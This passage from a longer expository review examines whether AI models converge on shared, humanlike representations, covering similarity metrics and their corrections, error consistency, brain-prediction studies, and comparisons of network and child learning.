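where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. Suppose cups and saucers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the similarity is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for words, and both learners would arrive at the same similarities.

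Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Many captions suit the same photograph, and Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models' representations to agree less where two kinds of data carry different information.

Philosophers have objected to the claim about reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' codes align, but argues that the probability distribution behind events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what an internal state represents. For example, the first two networks of the mushroom society share an activity that correlates with both poison and a green tint, and their agreement wouldn't show which one the activity represents.

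### What survives correction

Bigger models can also score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is that if a network has many internal units and researchers test it on few inputs, chance alone makes its table of similarities look somewhat like an unrelated network's. CKA's chance level grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that reached 8 in the Platonic comparison. The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the networks' width.

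The other problem comes from depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a good match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They do this many times and find the score $c$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

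$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\ 0\right),$$

where $T$ is the original score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. The large model looks more similar at first, but both corrected scores are 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which Brbić sums up as "who is near whom" in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). A correlation of 0.45 leaves room for a weak trend in the overall layout, though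 Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

#### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences. CKA is global and depends on distances, while the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into a tree by repeatedly adding the shortest link between two groups that are still separate, then counts how many links two models' trees share. This score also rose with capability after correction, so the paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

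Much of the tree is local. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour (unless there are ties), and these links make up more than half of it. If inputs have the same nearest neighbours in two models, the models' trees will therefore be fairly similar, even if the models differ in other ways.

You and colleagues also tested agreement about distances, by giving each shared link a weight

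$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling. As they lowered $\tau$, which makes the test stricter, similarity fell and the trend with capability flattened. But the strict versions are very strict. If one model makes a link 10% longer than the other does, the link keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau = 1$ and less than 0.01% at $\tau = 0.01$. Models could fail the stricter test and still have roughly similar distances.

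#### More pictures to choose from

Whether two models agree on an input's nearest neighbour also depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be the only other car. It will then be the nearest in both models, even if one represents cars mainly by pose and the other by make. With millions of pictures, each model can have a closer match, and the two matches may differ.

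Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of pictures as neighbours, the score stayed stable. So the two models agree about broad categories but much less about details.

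Two people might also fail to find the same ten neighbours among 15 million pictures. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Models of the same kind therefore agree about details, and the disagreement is mostly between models that learned from pictures and models that learned from text.

On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words per caption. Agreement reached 83–92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% by another measure, which ranks all pairs of pictures by distance and compares the rankings.

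Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend, testing 55 models on the same 1,024 pictures. When they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, similarity to DINOv2 levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores worse than a simple average would have. When they measured it by text prediction or a commonsense test, the trend partly continued. The vision model stayed the same throughout, so it may have set the limit, although similarity levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

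These results fit a weak version of the convergence view. Models trained on quite different data group the world into similar broad categories, and better models have tended to do so more. But this trend may already have stopped for recent language models. The kind of data also still strongly affects the details, and a child and a language model learn from different kinds.

### Similar codes and different answers

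Even when models' internal representations match, the models may use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. In its main analysis of 14 models, representations were more similar on the problems that at most four models solved (average CKA 0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). If models become alike by representing reality correctly, they should have been more alike on the problems they solved.

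Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, while questions about science or everyday life can be answered in more ways. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Their explanation agrees with Huh and colleagues' argument that demanding tasks leave few solutions, but it also implies that many tasks aren't demanding in this way.

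CKA is a doubtful measure here. Each group contained only about 200 problems, far fewer than the models' internal units, so the chance level must have been high. The untrained models mentioned earlier scored 0.864, and trained ones scored 0.612. But the hard and easy groups were about the same size, and the nearest-neighbour score showed the same difference (0.645 and 0.584), so the direction of the result is probably right.

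The models also seemed to diverge as they produced their answers. The researchers located the layer at which a simple classifier could first predict whether a model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models read the problem in similar ways but solve it differently. But the study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop.

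Some information about correctness carried over between models. A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted whether another model would be right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%. Removing this information changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers. Since the classifier was only about three points better than that baseline, there was little shared information to remove, and the small effect is weak evidence about how models reason.

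### Whether models make people's mistakes

Nobody can record the whole of a person's internal code for a picture, so many comparisons with people use behaviour instead. Accuracy alone says little, because two observers can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones. If the observers are correct on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a fraction

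$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency compares this with the fraction $c_{\text{obs}}$ actually observed:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to be both right or both wrong on 68 pictures. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, then $\kappa = (0.80-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or about 0.38. A score of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures, and 0 that they failed together only as often as chance predicts.

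*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Ninety people classified the pictures in 85,120 trials. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but their mistakes differed from people's. The models tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when one had learned from labels and another without them.

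This is direct evidence that models can resemble each other without resembling people, as in the mushroom case. But Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many pictures often made mistakes more like people's. That favours the convergence view, although larger collections also tend to be more varied, so either size or variety could be responsible.

Small differences between models on this measure are unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) calculated margins of error for earlier results. The gap between people and models remained, but many of the reported differences between models weren't statistically significant.

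*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy. The convergence view predicts this trend between models. But the trend may also come from models training on the same text and on each other's output, and it doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes.

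### Judgements of similarity

Researchers can also ask people which things seem alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, say a hammer, a wrench and a banana, and chooses the one that fits least well. To get a network's choice, researchers pair the two objects whose internal representations are most similar and take the one left over. Random choices would match the person's a third of the time.

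*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision models with people on this task and on ratings of similarity. A model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it agreed with people. Its training data and objective had a much larger effect, and models trained on larger, more varied datasets did better than those trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers concluded that scaling alone probably wouldn't produce concepts that match ours.

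They also found that a simple linear adjustment, fitted to one set of human judgements, made models agree better with people on two other sets. Evidently the models' codes already contained much of the information people use, but gave it the wrong weight. For example, a vision model might record that a hammer and a wrench are both tools and still place each closer to objects of the same colour than to the other tool.

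In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues later trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements, then used it to adjust other large vision models. The adjusted models agreed with people more often, including on broad distinctions such as living and non-living things, and did better on several ordinary machine learning tasks. If humanlike organisation makes models more useful, companies have a reason to want it. But these models needed training on human judgements to get it, because ordinary training for performance hadn't produced it.

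### Predicting brain activity

To compare a network with a brain, researchers usually show both the same images or sentences. They fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded brain activity from the network's activity, then test it on new inputs. The formula can rely on only the parts of the network's activity that improve the prediction, so a good prediction shows that the network contains information related to the brain's response, but not that the two are organised alike. Larger networks also provide more activity to fit. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such fits can inflate the scores, and other work in which the choice of measure changed which models looked most like the brain.

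#### Vision

Early results favoured convergence. In 2014, Yamins and others found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted activity in the higher visual cortex. Huh and colleagues cite this as support for the Platonic hypothesis, and suggest that brains and networks become alike because they face similar tasks and data.

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the trend had reversed. In three experiments, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were worse at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Maps of which parts of a picture drove this activity suggested that accurate networks relied on different features from the ones the cortex used. When the researchers also trained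 networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important, higher accuracy no longer came with worse predictions of brain activity.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) reports a less negative result from more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions. As the models grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of people and monkeys, but their ability to predict brain activity levelled off. The two studies disagree about whether better models have become worse at predicting activity in the visual cortex or have merely stopped improving. In both, higher accuracy no longer reliably makes a vision model more like the brain, contrary to the simplest form of the convergence view.

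#### Language

The best-known result on language is much more favourable. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested 43 language models against recordings of brain activity in people reading or hearing language. The best transformers predicted nearly all of the activity in response to sentences that any model could be expected to predict, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Pope's argument leads one to expect this kind of match if the brain's language areas also work by prediction.

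*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three sets of recordings that many of these studies use, and found simpler explanations for some of the success. Brain activity changes slowly, so it looks similar at two nearby moments whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign moments at random to fitting and testing, a formula can predict well using only how close together the moments are. Under random splits, a feature that tracked only closeness in time did better than the language models. Untrained language models had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, but on one set of recordings the length and position of each sentence accounted for their success. Trained models explained some additional brain activity, but not much of that seemed to depend on sophisticated processing of the sentence.

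The link between capability and brain match has also weakened. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language network improved mainly as they learned the rules of language, and it tracked their later gains in world knowledge and reasoning less closely. Once the models predicted words better than people do, further improvement no longer came with a closer match. Size made no reliable difference when the researchers gave the formula the same number of features from each model.

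This may be due more to the language network than to the models. Other parts of the brain handle much of our reasoning and knowledge of the world, so the match with those parts could still be growing even if the match with the language areas has stopped improving.

### Generality, human data or deliberate training

The convergence view requires that systems become alike because they can do many things. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from this view. If greater scale and ability push models towards an ideal representation, and brains share that representation, then greater scale and ability should also make models more like brains. The results on vision and language support this prediction only up to a point, after which the match levels off or, in Linsley and colleagues' experiments, gets worse.

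There is some evidence that generality makes models more alike. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, became less similar to language models after further training on the narrower task of sorting photographs into fixed categories. But this training no longer used captions, so the loss of human language could explain the drop equally well. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites experiments by Zeyu Li and others (2025) in which overlap in data and overlap in tasks both made models more alike.

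Human-made data can't be the only cause of similarity between models. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models that predict how atoms interact. The models differ in design and data, yet they represent atoms' surroundings in very similar ways, and those representations reflect the regularities of the periodic table. This similarity doesn't depend on how people write or what they photograph. But all seven models predict the same kind of physical quantity, so they are more like the narrow arithmetic case than a general mind.

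Colour shows how hard it can be to separate the world from people's descriptions of it. Huh and colleagues compared a standard map of how different colours look to people with two other maps, one built from language models' codes for 20 colour words and one from how often pixels of different colours occur close together in photographs. All three had roughly the same layout. The language models could have picked up human colour perception from human writing, but the photographs contain no words. Even so, people chose what to photograph, and cameras record colour in three channels because human eyes do.

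Separating these causes requires varying the learner and the data independently. Raugel and colleagues (2025) did this for vision in *Disentangling the factors of convergence between brains and computer vision models*. They trained versions of one transformer, DINOv3, that differed in size, length of training and type of training image (everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells), then compared them with recordings from human brains. Larger size, longer training and everyday photographs each made a model more like the brain, and models that combined all three were the most similar.

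Scale therefore contributes to the resemblance, at least within one family of models, but it contributes most when the system learns from the kind of scenes people see. A large model trained only on satellite images would presumably become very good at interpreting them without coming to see as we do. There is no equivalent experiment for language models, because the text they learn from comes from people, directly or through other models.

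## Whether networks learn as people learn

Comparing finished systems can't settle whether AI will learn as humans do. Researchers can also compare the order in which networks and people learn things, how much experience they need, the lasting effects of early experience, and what they forget. Language models complicate the comparison because they learn in two ways. Training changes their weights, and afterwards they can learn from the text they are given without any change to those weights. Either kind of learning could resemble human learning even if the other doesn't.

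### The order in which networks learn pictures

Separately trained networks learn the same pictures in much the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random weights and recorded which pictures each copy got right at many points in training. They gave every picture an accessibility score,

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f_i^{e}(x)=y\big],$$

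where $f_i^e$ is copy $i$ after $e$ passes through the data, $N$ is the number of copies and $E$ is the set of points checked. For example, a picture that every copy gets wrong at the first two checks and right at the next three scores 0.6.

If the copies had learned independently, a typical picture would have been classified correctly by about 40% of them when their average accuracy was 40%. Instead, most pictures were classified correctly by nearly all of the copies or by almost none. The scores for ResNet-50 also correlated at 0.97 with those for DenseNet and at 0.87 with those for AlexNet, a much weaker network. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

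The common order in which networks learn pictures depends on both the learner and the data. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether some pictures are easier for any learner by using AdaBoost, a method that builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. On CIFAR-10, its learning order correlated at only 0.35 with that of the networks. When AdaBoost worked from the features of a trained network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. The networks' common order disappeared when the labels were random, or when the pictures were artificial stripes in overlapping categories.

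This is good evidence that different convolutional networks have similar learning dynamics. But the study didn't test people, and the AdaBoost result shows that a different kind of learner can learn the same pictures in a different order.

### From broad to fine

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed why a network would do the same. They used a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two tables of weights in turn:

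$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output $\hat{y}$ is a list of predicted properties. A single table could compute anything these two can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

The training data have a table of correlations $\Sigma$ between items and properties, which can be split into separate patterns, called modes:

$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

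In each mode, $v_\alpha$ describes a distinction between items, $u_\alpha$ gives the properties that go with it, and $s_\alpha$ measures its strength in the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that, if the weights start small and learning is gradual, each mode grows in the network from a small starting value $a_0$ to its full strength $s$ according to

$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

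where $\tau$ sets the overall speed. This curve is S-shaped, so the network seems to learn almost nothing about a distinction for a while and then learns it quickly. Setting $a(t)=s/2$ gives the time at which a mode is half learned:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

Stronger modes therefore come first. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, much like one of the paper's examples. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. With $a_0=0.01$, the modes are:

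| Mode | Strength | Half learned at | Final contribution to "the salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.05τ | +0.25 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 1.49τ | +0.25 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 2.30τ | −0.50 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 2.30τ | 0 |

The last column adds up to zero, as it should. But the network learns the two positive contributions before the negative one, so its value for "the salmon can fly" rises to about 0.3 before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this with false beliefs that children hold for a time and can't have learned from experience, such as the belief that worms have bones. A network with a single layer of weights learns all of these modes at the same rate, so its value for "the salmon can fly" stays at zero throughout.

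Networks match children in the general pattern of learning, but not in the timing. However, people often learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", before "animal" or "robin". In the strict hierarchies that Saxe and colleagues analysed, networks always learn the broadest distinction first. They learn a middle level first only if the data are arranged differently.

The network in this proof can only list properties. This similarity to children comes from depth, gradual learning and the structure of the data, not from AI becoming more general. Researchers had already seen it in small networks.

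### Words and grammar

Language allows a more detailed comparison because researchers know a good deal about what children say at each age. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers and two recurrent networks on books and Wikipedia, and tracked how they learned 611 words from a standard checklist for parents. They measured each word's surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w)$, which falls as the model predicts the word better. They counted a word as learned when its average surprisal had fallen halfway from the level expected from guessing to the lowest level the model reached. If those levels are 15 and 5 bits, the model learns the word at 10 bits, when it gives the word a probability of about 1 in 1,000. For children, the age of acquisition was the age at which half of them say the word.

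| | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | Learned earlier | Learned earlier |
| Variation explained by frequency alone | 91–94% | 1% |
| Words for concrete things | No effect | Learned earlier |
| Longer words | Learned earlier | Learned later |
| Words found in longer sentences | Learned later by three of the four | Learned later |

The models resembled each other much more than they resembled children. All four began by predicting words from their overall frequency, then roughly from pairs of words, and only later used more of the context. Children can see the ball that someone is naming, which probably explains why concreteness matters to them and not to a text-only model. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since a child can understand a word long before saying it. The models were also small and trained only on text, so the results may not hold for current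 models that learn from images too.

The evidence from grammar seems more favourable to convergence. For *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different random starts and tested them throughout on 96 language skills. The copies learned 64 of the skills, and the orders in which they learned them had an average correlation of 0.743. The researchers then compared three skills with the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children. Children produce simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, subject–verb agreement appeared in these three structures in the same order.

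Evanson and colleagues put the odds of a model learning three skills in the same order as children by chance at one in six, and multiplied those odds across 46 models to get an extremely small probability. But the models had the same design and training text, and they tend to learn everything in a similar order. If they share an order, the comparison with children is closer to a single test, with a one in six chance of a match.

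The models also passed the hardest test partly by using a shortcut, which was to match the verb to the nearest noun. This works for "The cat of the lady is hungry" but fails for "The cat of the ladies is hungry". On sentences of the second kind that had relative clauses, the models did no better than chance. A larger GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored above 75%, so more data can replace the shortcut with something closer to the grammatical rule that people know.

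The models may also have differed from children in the order in which they learned. They began to improve on easy and hard skills at the same time, though at different speeds. It is unclear whether children also learn in parallel or finish one stage before starting the next, because nobody can test a toddler every few minutes.

### Transfer at the start of training

Adversarial transfer also develops over training, and it begins surprisingly early. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every training step. Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected for random directions. After one step, in which each network was trained on 128 pictures, the average angle in one pair was below 40 degrees. Both networks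 were still no more accurate than chance, and their accuracy began to improve at the third step for one and the tenth for the other.

BenShmuel attributes this to the first changes that training makes to the weights. In a fully connected network, the change to each unit in the first layer is a weighted sum of the pictures in the batch. These changes tend to line up even when two networks are trained on different pictures, probably because pictures have a lot in common, such as large areas of similar brightness. The average angle between two networks' changes was about 74 degrees, well below the 89 expected by chance. If the first step is large, the changes outweigh the random starting values, and the adversarial directions line up as well. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, strengthens the effect because its first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however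 small the gradient.

The early alignment may also last. BenShmuel trained two pairs of convolutional networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, changing only the learning rate. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions was very different in each pair.

BenShmuel's method weakens the evidence because it measures angles rather than successful attacks, and counts an angle of 140 degrees as 40. Two networks with nearly opposite directions would therefore look well aligned, even though an attack on one would push the other towards the correct answer.

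Even so, the result makes transfer harder to interpret. If two networks can become aligned before either can tell a cat from a dog, some of the alignment between trained networks may come from the training procedure rather than from features both have learned. The result does show that different networks start learning in a similar way, but the reason has little to do with general ability. A brain that adjusted its connections by a different rule needn't start learning in the same way.

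### How much language a learner needs

Language models differ from people most obviously in how much data they learn from. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) puts an English-learning child's input at about 10 million words a year. BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on about 3.3 billion words, and Chinchilla, from 2022, on 1.4 trillion. At that rate, a child would take about 140,000 years to encounter as many words as Chinchilla did. Chang and Bergen use a lower estimate of about 19 million words in a child's first four years, which would double the gap.

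Leading models have moved further from how people learn as they became more capable. But companies train models on a trillion words because they want them to know subjects such as law and chemistry, which young children don't know. A fairer comparison is how well a network can learn a language from the number of words a child hears.

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn when their training text is limited to 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the competition's leading entries and some related models. The most common test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after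 training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Guessing would score 0.5, and individual people score about 0.9. GPT-BERT came from the 2024 competition, and the 2025 winners in the comparison didn't beat it.

Ten times as much text added only 0.05 to the score, so a network can learn much of basic grammar from an amount of language that a child might hear. This supports the idea that a general learner needs few built-in rules. But the scores are weaker evidence of humanlike learning than they look, because models usually go through their text several times. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion. The organisers defended repeated passes, arguing that people can go back to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this as a description of how children learn grammar. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*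 (2026) notes that the rules now allow ten passes but set no limit on computation.

The strongest entries also learn in a less humanlike way, by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas a listener has to understand a sentence as it arrives. GPT-2, which uses only the earlier words, scored just 0.75 when trained on the official BabyLM text of 100 million words.

Models do worse on the constructions at the centre of the debate about innate grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" and not the first. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few such sentences to learn the rule from examples alone, so they must have an innate bias towards it. Bazin and colleagues review experiments in which models trained on transcripts of conversations with children didn't follow this rule reliably. GPT-2 scored 0.65 on a wider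 test of such constructions after training on 10 million words, and it hardly beat chance on questions even after 50 million. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is close to an adult's.

Making the training text more like a child's experience gave no consistent benefit. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of child-oriented conversation got the same score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Presenting simple sentences first didn't reliably help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models are different kinds of learner. The evidence about speech addressed to children is ambiguous, because Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn to talk. But all of a young child's language is spoken or signed, so conversation should help a humanlike learner more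 than an encyclopedia does.

These results come mostly from English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 competition. Its results may show whether the same limits appear in other languages.

### New objects from a few pictures

Networks can be compared with adults as well as with babies. Adults also learn new things from few examples, and they bring years of experience to the task, much as a trained network brings its earlier training. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested 70 adults on 64 pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects. A picture of one object appeared for about a fifth of a second, and the participant pressed one of two keys and then found out whether the answer was right. No picture appeared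 twice, so memorising pictures didn't help.

After a single example, people were right 65% of the time. They needed about four examples to reach 75%, and six to reach 90% of their final accuracy.

Lee and DiCarlo compared them with 2,408 models, each made from one layer of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and a simple rule for learning from feedback. The network itself stayed fixed. It turned each picture into a list of numbers $x$, and only the weights $w$ of a final decision layer changed:

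$$w \leftarrow w + \beta x.$$

The number $\beta$ depends on the feedback and on which of seven learning rules the model uses. If a choice earns a reward, the rule makes the model more likely to make the same choice for similar pictures.

Every model did worse than people over the first five pictures, but by the hundredth, many were at least as accurate. The best models also tended to do worse on the pairs of objects that people found difficult, which suggests that they and people rely on some of the same visual information. The choice of network layer accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how humanlike the models' learning was, and the choice of learning rule for less than 0.1%.

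This supports the view that much of human learning consists of simple adjustments on top of a good representation. It doesn't show that the brain built its representation as the networks did, by gradient descent on labelled photographs. The gap over the first few pictures also remained in an experiment with only one picture of each object. People did better than the leading models when the object changed size or the new picture was blurred, noisy or missing pixels.

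Deeper layers produced more humanlike learning, so more advanced visual features seem to make a network learn more like people do. But all of these are older convolutional networks, and Lee and DiCarlo trained only the last layer. A current model that can compare several pictures within one prompt might do better on the first few examples.

### Early experience and forgetting

An animal that can see through only one eye early in life may permanently have poor vision in the other, even after the cause is gone. The same deprivation does much less harm in an adult. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports a similar effect in artificial networks. Networks trained on blurred pictures for long enough early in training never fully recovered after switching to sharp ones. Starting with upside-down pictures had no such lasting effect.

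*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) traces these periods to competition between sources of information, and shows that they depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. A simplified case with two eyes that see the same thing shows how this could work. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the paths from the two eyes, which together should reach $s$. In a deep linear network with two layers in each path,

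$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{2a}{\tau}(s-a-b),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{2b}{\tau}(s-a-b).$$

Each path grows in proportion to its current strength, so the ratio between them stays the same once both eyes are open. Suppose $s=1$ and one eye is covered until the open eye's path has reached 0.5, while the other is still at 0.01. The paths then finish at about 0.98 and 0.02. With a single layer, the factors $2a$ and $2b$ disappear, so both paths grow equally and finish at about 0.75 and 0.25, which leaves the covered eye at a much smaller disadvantage.

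Biology isn't needed to explain this striking similarity between brains and networks. But the similarity again appears in very simple systems, so it doesn't show that AI becomes more humanlike as it becomes more capable. Finding exactly when such a period occurs in a network is still a research problem, according to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025).

The best-known critical period in people is for language: a second language becomes harder to learn after childhood. Language models don't seem to have this difficulty. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) delayed the second language in a model's training and found no such disadvantage. They could produce the disadvantage by making the weights harder to change partway through training. This fits the idea that human brains become less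 flexible on a biological schedule, which ordinary training doesn't include.

Networks also forget in a way that people mostly don't. When training moves to new material, gradient descent can overwrite what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how this happens. Task A requires the weights to add up to 2, and gradient descent finds (1, 1). Task B requires the first weight to be 0. Training on B alone then changes the weights to (0, 1), which add up to only 1, so the model fails task A. Training on both tasks together would have led to (0, 2), which solves both.

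Networks therefore forget more because of the order in which they see training data than because they lack capacity. In Hacohen and colleagues' experiments, networks saw the same pictures repeatedly and rarely forgot one they had learned. People can study French for a year and then chemistry without having to start French again from nothing, although they forget some of it. Researchers can reduce forgetting in networks by mixing old data with the new or by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. But size and generality alone don't prevent it, because training only on new data does nothing directly to preserve abilities that those data don't require.

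### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can avoid this kind of forgetting by learning within its context, the text and other input it is currently processing. If someone explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it at once, with no change to its weights. This speed is much closer to that of a person learning a game. However, the model loses what it has learned when the context ends, unless software saves it.

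Researchers disagree about which human processes to compare with a model's training and its learning in context. If training corresponds to childhood, models need vastly more experience than people. If it corresponds to evolution and childhood together, an adult learning a game should be compared with a model learning in context, and the gap is much smaller. But the genome is far too small to hold as much knowledge as a large model's weights. Much of what a model learns in training therefore corresponds to what a child learns after birth, and the model uses far more language to learn it.

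In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues made the classic case that human learning differs in kind from that of neural networks. They argued that people build models of how things work as well as finding patterns, using an understanding of objects, causes and other people's goals that they have from early in life. For example, a person can recognise and redraw a new handwritten character after seeing it once. In the Atari game *Frostbite*, a leading program of the time trained for more than 900 hours of play and still did badly compared with people who had practised for about two hours. People could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score.

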